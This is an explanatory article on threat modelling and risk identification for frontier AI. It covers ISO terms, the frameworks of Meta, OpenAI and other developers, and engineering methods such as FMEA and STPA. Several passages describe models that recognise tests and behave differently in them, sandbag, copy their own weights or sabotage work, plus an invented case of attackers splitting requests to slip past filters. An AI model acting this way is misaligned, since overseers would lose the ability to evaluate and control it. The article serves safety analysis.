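# Threat modelling and systematic risk identification for advanced AI systems

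## What it means to identify a risk from an AI system

Risk identification is the stage of risk management in which people work out what could go wrong, before estimating how likely or how damaging it would be. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have practised it for decades. It is much newer in artificial intelligence, where most of the effort goes into general-purpose models and systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing software and answering scientific questions. Their developers look for risks mainly by threat modelling, which means writing out the steps that could lead to a harm, and by sorting possible harms into lists.

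The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". The definition comes from ISO's risk management vocabulary, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). A full description covers the source of the risk, what might happen, why, and the consequences. People identifying risks can draw on historical data, theory, expert opinion and the needs of those affected by the outcome.

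### The place of identification in risk management

ISO's general standard on the subject, ISO 31000, arranges the work as a sequence. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adapt that sequence to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems:

1. **Planning.** The organisation decides which system it is examining, what it wants to protect and how much risk it will accept.
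2. **Identification.** It looks for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place.
3. **Analysis.** It gathers information about each risk and estimates likelihood and severity.
4. **Evaluation.** It compares those estimates with the criteria from planning and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. **Mitigation.** It reduces the risk until it is.

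Analysts and engineers can only estimate and reduce risks that somebody has identified. ISO notes that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, "can contain unidentified risk". So an organisation can analyse, evaluate and mitigate the risks it knows about without error and still be exposed to one it never thought of.

Some developers have promised to identify risks by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's process covers "systemic" risks, roughly those that are specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The developer lists candidate risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights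 and society, using what it knows about its own model, similar models, past incidents and near misses. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate, decides which ones count as systemic, and writes scenarios for each of those. If the risks later turn out to be unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again from identification.

The code also requires developers to consider four risks that its drafters chose in advance, whatever else they find. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

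### An example system and the words for describing it

An invented example makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A developer offers a general-purpose model online. The model can browse the web and run code. Automated filters scan what customers do with it and flag apparent misuse. A staff team reads the flags and can suspend an account or withdraw the model.

A **risk source** is anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. A **hazard** is a risk source that is a state or property of a system and can lead to harm when conditions are bad enough. The model's skill at finding flaws in other people's software is a hazard, and so is the state in which the filters have flagged an account but nobody has read the flag. A vague rule about who may withdraw the model at weekends is better described as just a risk source, because it has no effect unless a flag has gone unread. The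 line between the two is not sharp, and Chin acknowledges drawing it somewhat subjectively. Chin counts model capabilities as hazards because the same ability can serve medical research or a weapons programme.

An **event** is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and under ISO's definition it can also be something expected that fails to happen, such as a suspension that never comes. A **consequence** is the outcome of an event. (ISO allows for good consequences as well as bad ones, but in work on AI safety the word nearly always means harm.)

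Chin applies the terms to weapons of mass destruction in three steps: a model has CBRN capabilities, someone releases a CBRN agent, and many people are injured or die. These steps show what to fear, but they give an engineer very little to work with because they omit everything between them that might have stopped the disaster.

A **risk scenario** fills in those gaps with one specific sequence of events from a risk source to a harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) expect a well-formed scenario to name the initiating hazard, the conditions that have to hold beforehand, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the points at which a barrier could hold or fail, and the final harm. For the example system, a scenario might begin with a small criminal group opening an account and splitting its work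 into requests that each look like routine maintenance. The filters flag two of forty sessions, but the flags arrive on a Friday evening and nobody reads them until Monday. By then the model has found a weakness in a hospital's remote login and run code that exploits it, and the hospital loses access to its patient records for six days. A reader can now question specific steps, such as whether better filters would have caught more than two sessions, or whether weekend cover would have cost less.

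The scenario also shows why testing the model alone would not have been enough. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself, so a score on a hacking test is one input to a risk model. Samwald and colleagues' catalogue of risk sources covers the model's *capabilities* (what it can do), its *propensities* (what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals) and its *affordances* and context (the tools it can reach, the amount of human oversight, the number of users). The unread flag falls under affordances and context. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frontier safety frameworks, the published rules on which severe risks a developer tracks and how it responds to them, concentrate on capabilities and propensities and treat context less systematically. An analyst following such a framework might test the example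 model's hacking skill thoroughly without checking the weekend rota.

### Threat actors, and risks that have none

A **threat actor** is a person, group or AI system that deliberately causes harm. Analysts need to specify the attacker before they can say whether a model could help, because the answer depends on the attacker's skills and resources. A beginner may gain a lot from a model that adds nothing to a professional team's skills, but may be unable to use help that a well-funded laboratory would find valuable.

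In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers' assumptions about the attacker are routinely implicit, inconsistent or unsupported by evidence. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to medical researchers registering their analysis plan before a trial. One of Zhang's examples is Anthropic's acknowledgement in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. This description names an actor, but two readers could assume very different budgets. The EU code is more precise about one class of attacker.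 It defines "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an operation, with major attack infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the target.

The actor can also be an AI model. Samwald and colleagues include models among possible insider threats, for instance a model that copies its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) out of secure storage.

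In some cases there is no threat actor. Suppose an honest customer asks the example model to tidy up a shared database, and the model deletes records that another department needed. An analyst who starts by asking who would want to abuse the system will probably miss this case. This is the practical reason some authors dislike the term "threat modelling". Chin objects that it implies a threat actor, when some AI risks have no clear one. Samwald and colleagues choose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, though they note that people often use the terms interchangeably. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with adversaries. In their usage, risk modelling always includes both building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity.

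Other sources use "threat" more loosely. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used "threat modeling" to cover sources of harm with no adversary, and ISO's definition of a threat, a potential source of danger or harm, doesn't require an adversary either. In this broad sense, a **threat model** is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and on which assumptions. Considering sources of harm that involve no adversary matters more than which term the analyst uses.

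### Why AI is a hard case

Safety standards usually begin from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. Some established methods depend on having one. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts take each part of a process and ask what happens if there is none of something, or more or less of it than the designers intended, such as more flow through a pump. A model that one customer uses to draft contracts and another uses to run laboratory software has no single intended use to deviate from. The analyst also has to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

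Developers also learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Touzet and colleagues explain that training adjusts billions or trillions of values to fit data, which gives the developer no blueprint of the system's internal logic. Developers therefore have to run experiments, whereas an aircraft engineer can see from a drawing what each component is for. They also continue to discover what a model can do after initial training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute a growing share of progress to techniques that developers apply afterwards, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on an answer. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

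Analysts also have few accidents to learn from. US aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody has the operating record to check a comparable figure for the example system. Databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many of them depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that drew public attention. The safeguards are also new, so an analyst can list "automated filters" under existing controls without knowing much about how often they work.

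Finally, the circumstances of use change quickly. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers often assess a model early in its life, but many harms appear only when other companies build it into their own products. If a customer connects the example model to a payroll system, the list of hazards changes even though the model is the same.

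In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They conclude that these techniques will not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should still use them, and should combine several rather than rely on one. Touzet and colleagues go further and treat uncertainty about the risks as a reason for structured identification, since writing out causal steps is one of the few ways to reduce it. This seems right, but it does not establish that any particular method finds most of the risks. Establishing that requires a way to measure what share of them a method finds.

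### How to tell whether an analysis was any good

Suppose the example system has 20 real hazards, and a team reports 12 hazards, of which 9 are real. **Completeness**, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the real hazards that the analysis finds, here 9 out of 20, or 0.45. **Precision** is the share of the reported hazards that are real, here 9 out of 12, or 0.75. The team has missed 11 real hazards and will waste some effort on 3 that do not exist.

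A team can easily raise either recall or precision by letting the other fall. For example, a team that reported 60 suspected hazards, including 18 of the 20 real ones, would have a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.30. Low precision may be acceptable at the identification stage, because later analysis can discard a false alarm but cannot recover a hazard that nobody reported. It stops being acceptable when staff have time to investigate only a dozen items. Both measures also count every hazard equally, so a team with a recall of 0.45 may have found all of the serious hazards or none of them.

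**Agreement between analysts** is how far separate people or teams, using the same method on the same system, report the same hazards. Suppose a system has 20 real hazards and two teams each report 12, of which 9 are real. If only 6 items appear on both lists, all of them real, the teams agree on a third of the 18 different items they named. Agreement this low means that what a developer learns about its system depends on which team it asks. Pooling the lists gives 12 of the 20 real hazards, which raises recall from 0.45 to 0.60. If the two lists had been identical, agreement would have been perfect, but pooled recall would have stayed at 0.45. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the lists are complete, because both teams can miss the same hazards.

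Experts can judge precision by checking each reported item. Recall is harder to judge because nobody has a full list of a real system's hazards. Researchers have to use a substitute for that list, such as another group's findings or later accidents, though this substitute may also be incomplete.

Analysts use five competing approaches to identify risks from AI systems. Some start from a catastrophe and work backwards to its causes. Others look for hazards in the whole system, including its people and procedures, most prominently with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). A third group reasons as an attacker would, with aids such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack on software. A fourth assigns probabilities to each step of a scenario, and a fifth writes or acts out possible futures to see what risks emerge. Advocates of these approaches disagree over whether to concentrate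 on a few severe harms or cover the whole range, for which published lists now run to more than 1,700 entries. They also disagree over whether numbers add knowledge or only appear to, and over how much of the work AI systems could do. Two questions of measurement underlie these disputes: how much each method misses, and whether a second team would have found the same risks.

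## Working backwards from a few catastrophes

Several of the largest AI developers identify risks by naming an outcome that must not happen, such as a cyberattack that kills many people, and working out what would have to happen first. This gives them one or more causal pathways, which they turn into threat scenarios with particular actors and steps. In each scenario, they look for a step that the attacker, or the model acting alone, cannot manage today but that a better model might make possible. The level of ability at which a model would make that step possible becomes a **capability threshold**, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

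### Meta's procedure, step by step

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, follows this order closely. Meta holds workshops at which its own staff and, where relevant, outside specialists propose catastrophic outcomes and ways they might come about. They also draw on published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. An outcome enters the framework only if it meets four criteria:

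- It is plausible, meaning that analysts can trace a causal pathway to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way.
- It is catastrophic, with devastating and possibly irreversible effects on a large scale.
- It is net new, meaning that the same people could not bring it about at the same scale and cost without general-purpose AI.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

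Eight outcomes currently qualify: three in cybersecurity, three involving chemical or biological weapons, and two involving loss of control. Meta attaches twelve threat scenarios to them.

In one of the cybersecurity outcomes, AI makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out an attack causing large-scale casualties or heavy financial losses. In the scenario under this outcome, attackers break into an organisation with ordinary security for its type, spread through its network, and steal data or demand a ransom, all with far less time or money than they would need without frontier AI. Meta then lists the abilities that would let a model contribute, including running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms, writing malware that evades common defences, and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could.

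Testing happens in two stages. The model first attempts self-contained hacking puzzles with a single, lightly defended target, and testers measure how often it solves a puzzle at least once in ten tries. If the figure is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower and stops testing. This threshold is lower than it sounds, because a model with a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try has a 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰, or about 75%, chance of solving it at least once in ten. Meta wants these early tests to be sensitive, because a false alarm only leads to more testing. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high risk and moves on to realistic networks with several machines and standard defences. Completing one such attack from start to finish without triggering an alert would be enough to confirm the rating.

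A high rating means that releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and Meta will release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A critical rating applies when development alone could contribute to a scenario, or when the released model would be essential to one and no safeguard could prevent it. Until a 2026 revision, these ratings applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which was a harder test to meet, and Meta's response to a critical rating was to stop development. Its response now is to continue development with mitigations.

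Meta's analysts treated loss of control differently. They found that many routes to disaster involve the failure of the same few controls, so they made those failures the outcomes to prevent. They did not try to list the disasters that an uncontrolled system might cause, since many of those may be impossible to foresee. One failure is losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The other is losing the ability to monitor the model in use. This approach doesn't require a complete list of disasters, but it depends on the analysts having picked the right controls.

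Meta has already used the procedure for release decisions. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks enough to release the model Muse Spark in the Meta AI product. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a variant of the same model. Testers could not rule out that releasing the variant publicly without safeguards would contribute to one of the threat scenarios. This was enough for them to rate the unprotected model high risk, without having to show that it would help an attacker. They rated the protected model moderate risk or lower.

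### How other developers choose their domains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. Four closely match Meta's, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly informed them. The fifth is that the risk must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas meet the criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

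| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what tools offered in 2021, in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself using connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
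| AI self-improvement | The model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer would have done in 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI lists five other areas separately as research categories. These either need more threat modelling or matter mainly because they could weaken other safeguards. They include nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on tests.

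As with Meta, uncertainty about a model's capabilities is enough to trigger a response from OpenAI. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has since introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

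OpenAI also has a second list of risks, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document covers the four risks that the EU code prescribes, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had previously decided to handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The legal document also sets a far lower bar for severity, and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. So the risks that OpenAI's analysts look for in the same models depend partly on a definition of "severe" chosen before the analysis began.

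Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the same backward reasoning. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its "critical capability levels" at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of them. The framework's September 2025 version covers misuse (for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation), the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The threat models under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was rewritten in February 2026, cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and automated research.

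These lists overlap a great deal, but the overlap is weaker evidence that the companies found the right risks than it would be if each had worked alone. OpenAI borrowed criteria from Meta and credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with the original proposal for policies of this kind.

### The fishbone diagram

Engineers in other industries usually draw this kind of reasoning as a fishbone diagram, or Ishikawa diagram, after the Japanese quality-control specialist Kaoru Ishikawa. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the head of the fish, draws a spine behind it, and adds a rib for each broad group of causes. Smaller bones on each rib hold particular causes. The analyst keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" about each particular cause until they reach something that somebody could change.

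For the example system, the head might be an attack on hospitals that a criminal group carried out with the model's help. The ribs could be the attackers, the model, the filters, the staff and the hospitals. On the staff rib, the analyst asks why nobody suspended the account and finds that nobody had read the flag. The analyst then asks why nobody had read it, and finds that it arrived on a Friday evening and the company had paid for reviewers only during office hours.

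Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone diagram to AI companies because it is simple and gives some structure to brainstorming. They caution that it is poorly suited to non-linear interactions, in which the effect of one cause depends on another. Every line runs towards the head, so the analyst has nowhere to record that two causes affect each other.

Suppose the example system's filters flag 60% of attacks and produce 200 flags a day in total, which is as many as the staff can read. Engineers then make the filters more sensitive, so that they flag 90% of attacks but produce 900 flags a day. If the staff still read 200, chosen at random, they see 200/900 of the flagged attacks, or 20% of all attacks, down from 60% before the change. A fishbone diagram would show "weak filters" and "overloaded staff" as two separate causes, so strengthening the filters would look like an improvement.

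More elaborate diagrams can have the same difficulty. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of smaller failures, may be too simple by themselves for catastrophic AI risks, because those risks involve interacting technical, economic and political factors. They suggest adding causal mapping, in which analysts draw links between causes wherever they see them.

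### Earlier accounts of how AI could cause disaster

Researchers were reasoning backwards from AI catastrophes before companies wrote frameworks. Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two routes by which humanity could lose control of its future. In the first, people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, until nobody can steer them. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while they have to. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits one catastrophe into six claims that would all have to be true, so readers can dispute them one at a time. Later that year, a team at Google DeepMind reviewed the published threat models and sorted them by the technical cause of the failure and the path from there to catastrophe.

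These scenarios were mostly written to establish whether a catastrophe was plausible and how it would unfold. Developers also need to know when to act, and they use capability thresholds to try to decide this. But they have found some of the older scenarios hard to turn into thresholds. For example, Christiano's first route resembles what Meta calls loss of human oversight capacity, in which people gradually grow dependent on AI until they can no longer intervene effectively. Meta lists this among the threats that need more research before anyone can test for them rigorously.

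### Applying the method to the example system

The hospital attack in the previous section would probably not meet Meta's second criterion. One hospital without its records for six days is serious, but not a catastrophe in the frameworks' sense. An analyst working backwards would start with something larger, such as an attack that disables forty hospitals at once and leads to many deaths.

Suppose the actor in this scenario is a group of five criminals with modest skills. They would have to choose their targets, find an unknown flaw in remote-login software that many hospitals use, write code to exploit it, spread through each network unnoticed, and disable the records along with the backups. They can already choose targets and buy tools for disabling records, but they can't find the flaw, a task that might take a team of experts a month. The model would make the most difference at this step.

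The analyst therefore sets the threshold at the ability to find and exploit a flaw in widely used software that would take an expert team a month or more to find. (Meta uses the same period in one of its scenarios.) To test for this, the developer could give the model several programs with serious flaws that experts have found but not published. If the model succeeds, the developer strengthens its safeguards before release. If the model fails even with good tools and many attempts, the developer has some reason to think this group could not carry out this attack with it.

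The analyst has turned a vague fear about hospitals into an experiment that a few engineers could run in a week or two. The method helps much less with the case of the honest customer whose request led the model to delete another department's records. Nobody would call that catastrophic, so the analyst would exclude it before writing any scenarios.

### The case for starting from outcomes

Developers have few people who understand both AI and, say, virology, and working through a list of everything that could go wrong would use up their time on minor problems. OpenAI defends its high bar for severity on these grounds, saying it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size. Working backwards also helps analysts give a specific reason for discarding a possibility, which critics can then challenge. For example, Meta leaves nuclear weapons out of its main list because the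 biggest obstacle to building one is getting the materials, and a model that supplies expert information does not remove that obstacle.

The outcomes a developer wants to prevent also change more slowly than its models do. A developer that organised its work around its current model's abilities would have to start again with every release, whereas mass casualties from a cyberattack will still be worth preventing in five years. Meta makes this argument for its own framework, though it accepts that it may have to add or remove outcomes.

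In practice, the most persuasive argument for this approach is that each scenario leads to a test. A developer worried about AI and bioterrorism might decide that the scarce ingredient is, for example, the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work, and can then measure whether a model supplies it. The developer can also publish the threshold before it has the results, which makes a bad score harder to explain away.

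### Workshops and the outcomes nobody proposes

Backward reasoning needs an outcome to start from, and the frameworks contain very little method for identifying one. Meta says that its threat modelling exercises involve holding workshops with experts to identify new outcomes or scenarios, then designing assessments for them, though the exact format may vary. OpenAI refers to a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, outside feedback. Neither company describes a procedure for checking that participants have considered every part of the system, or a rule for deciding when they have looked hard enough. The inclusion criteria don't help, because they can only remove candidates that somebody has already proposed.

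Some of the criteria may even widen the gap. If a risk has to be measurable or possible to simulate before it can enter the main list, analysts will tend to track the dangers they already have tests for. OpenAI's research categories and Meta's list of emerging outcomes partly remedy this by keeping less developed risks in view, but they can only include risks that somebody has already thought of.

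The developers do not claim that their lists are complete. Meta acknowledges that there may always be "unknown unknowns" and commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year. It also runs exercises when a model gains new capabilities and looks at incidents and near misses. These are sensible ways to update a list, but they rely on either an expert's imagination or something that has already happened, and the frameworks exist largely to prevent unprecedented events.

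*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) gives some idea of how widespread the problem is. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a percentage on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasoning. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

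The graders assessed risk identification by looking at how companies classify known risks, search for unknown ones, and model the path from a risk to a harm. The median score was 16%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on finding unknown risks. For this, the graders wanted a commitment to open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers.

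Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what their staff do, and checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the graders, and a company might reasonably dispute whether practices from nuclear power are the right standard for such a young field. The graders say that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also finished before Meta published its current version. But the near-zero scores on unknown risks depend little on the choice of benchmark, because any standard for risk identification would include some way of finding risks that are not already on the list. Meta's newer version still leaves that to workshops with no fixed format.

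### Capability as a stand-in for risk

The other main objection is that developers measure capabilities, which Touzet and colleagues argue are only one source of risk. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, for example, a model counts as high risk when its capabilities could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. But the same hacking skill is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a thousand vetted customers use under close supervision.

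The developers can reply that they are deliberately measuring the worst case. Meta usually tests models without their safeguards and gives them the kinds of tools an attacker might have. If a model cannot perform the crucial step under those conditions, it will not perform it under stricter ones either. The developers are treating capability as a necessary condition, so they can rule out one route to harm if the model lacks the capability and look more closely if it has it. Meta also fits its cyber tests to the planned release. It tests the base model for internal use, adds software tools if customers will reach the model through a product or an online interface, and trains the model further if outsiders will be able to do so. It judges the strength of its safeguards later, when it estimates the remaining risk.

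This is a good reply as long as the tests reveal the most that a model can do. OpenAI doubts that they do, because people may later find better tools or prompts. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so a low score is much less reassuring. OpenAI therefore adds safety margins and treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule the capability out. A low score would be even less reassuring if the model had deliberately underperformed, which is why OpenAI studies sandbagging as a risk in its own right.

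A model's capabilities are also weak evidence of what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Meta has started to test propensities as well for loss of control. For example, it would require a model with certain advanced abilities to score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. The framework does not explain why 40% is enough or how the score relates to the chance of losing control.

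Outsiders generally have trouble checking the thresholds. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises moderate concerns about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and notes that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests behind them. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency against security. That is a fair reason for biological weapons, where a detailed scenario could serve as instructions, but readers still can't judge whether Meta has found the most important step.

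Capability thresholds seem most useful when the lack of a particular skill is what prevents a catastrophe and the developer has correctly identified that skill. They are much less informative when harm depends on how people and software are arranged around the model.

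## Examining the whole system for hazards

After deciding which harms they want to prevent, safety engineers prefer to find hazards by diagramming the whole system, including its people and procedures, and examining each part. They use this method rather than working from a list of feared outcomes because people who begin with a dramatic outcome tend to think of dramatic causes. For example, a group that starts from a cyberattack on forty hospitals is unlikely to ask who reviews flagged activity on a Saturday.

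Much of this position comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who argued in the early 2000s that a complex system can also cause harm while every part does what its designers intended. Until then, engineers had mostly explained accidents as chains of failures, in which one broken part or human mistake leads to the next. The example system's more sensitive filters came close to what Leveson described, because they worked as intended but the staff saw a smaller share of attacks. Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact, so nobody can establish it by checking each part separately.

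### Going through the parts one at a time

The older methods check each part and remain useful for finding ordinary faults. Engineers have used **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA) since the 1940s. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sets it out in six steps. The analyst lists what each part or step has to do, and then the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst describes the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10, then scores how often the cause is likely to occur and how likely the existing controls are to miss the problem. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

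One line of an FMEA for the example system might list "passes an attack that the customer has split into routine-looking requests" as a failure mode of the filters. Scores of 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection give a risk priority number of 432. Fixing failures in order of this number can put a nuisance ahead of a disaster. A rare disaster that scores 10, 1 and 4 gets 40, while a frequent nuisance that scores 3, 8 and 5 gets 120.

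In a **hazard and operability study** (HAZOP), the analyst applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to the design intent of each step. The procedures around a model have clear intents, although the model has no single one. Suppose the developer intends staff to read every flag within an hour. Applying "more" might produce this entry: "A filter update produces far more flags than intended, and staff read only a fraction of them. Check the staff's workload before changing the filters."

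The **structured what-if technique** (SWIFT) is quicker. A facilitator uses a prepared list of prompts to lead a group through "what if" questions about the whole system or a large piece of it, and the group records the consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes it wants. For the example system, the group might ask what happens if a customer connects the model to a payroll system, note that the filters have never handled payroll commands, and recommend testing them before allowing the connection. The group can cover a lot in a day, but it may miss interactions that none of the prompts suggest.

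Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered FMEA and HAZOP for a study of AI agents but decided against both. They thought FMEA less suited to risks that arise from how parts interact, and HAZOP unsuited to a system that may contain an adversary. Koessler and Schuett also left out techniques developed for hardware reliability, though they thought these might become more relevant later. An FMEA team could list "staff fail to read flags" and "filters produce too many flags" on separate lines, but the method gives the team no particular reason to connect them.

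### Following control through the system

**Systems-theoretic process analysis** (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, is a way of looking for those connections. Analysts treat safety as a control problem, in which people and software have to keep a process within limits and harm becomes possible when they do not. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which analysts carry out in order and often repeat as the system changes.

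At the first stage, the analyst identifies losses and hazards. A **loss** is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. So STPA does begin with feared outcomes, but these are few and very general, and nobody has to imagine how they would come about. Three would do for the example system:

- **L1:** People outside the company suffer injury or lose an essential service.
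- **L2:** Customers lose data.
- **L3:** Honest customers lose access to a service they depend on.

The analyst then draws a boundary around whatever the developer can control and looks for hazards inside it. A hospital's outdated login software lies outside the boundary, and the analyst treats it as one of the bad conditions that could turn a hazard into a loss. Three hazards lie inside:

- **H1:** Someone who is using the model for an attack still has access to it. (L1)
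- **H2:** The model can change data that its task does not involve. (L2)
- **H3:** A customer with urgent and legitimate work has no access. (L1, L3)

Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint that rules it out, for example that nobody who is using the model for an attack may have access to it. Carlucci and colleagues add two fallback constraints for each hazard. Someone or something must detect and end the hazardous state if the system enters it anyway, and there must be a way to repair the damage if a loss has occurred.

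The second stage is to map the **control structure**, which records who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI model. It constrains another part of the system by issuing commands, called **control actions**. It also has a **process model**, its picture of what it controls, which may be wrong or out of date. Analysts usually draw the control structure as a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

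| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the rota | Staff team | Monthly number of suspensions |
| Engineers | Set the filters' sensitivity | Filters | Share of test attacks flagged |
| Staff team | Suspend an account | Customer's access | Flags and appeals |
| Staff team | Withdraw the model | Model | Flags and outside reports |
| Customer | Grant permissions | Model | Model's account of its work |
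| Model | Run code | Customer's data and software | Output of the code |

The table shows two problems. The managers learn how many accounts the staff suspend but not how long the flags wait, so they have no reason to change the rota. The engineers learn how many test attacks the filters flag but not how many flags anyone reads, so more sensitive filters will always look like an improvement to them.

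At the third stage, the analyst looks for contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard. Such a case is an **unsafe control action**, and it can take four forms. The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. With six control actions, the analyst has 24 questions, many of which will have several answers. The analyst ignores causes and existing safeguards at this stage. At the fourth stage, the analyst writes **loss scenarios** that explain how each unsafe control action could happen, or how a correct command could fail to work.

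### Suspending an account, in four unsafe forms

The control action "suspend an account" shows how the last two stages work. In its first unsafe form, the staff do not suspend an account whose owner is using the model to attack a hospital (H1). In one loss scenario, a reviewer reads both flags the account has raised and dismisses them. Each flag shows a single session that looks like routine maintenance, and the reviewer's screen does not show the account's other 38 sessions. The filters have flagged the right account, and the reviewer has made a reasonable decision on the information available. The resulting safety requirement is that a reviewer must see an account's whole history before dismissing a flag.

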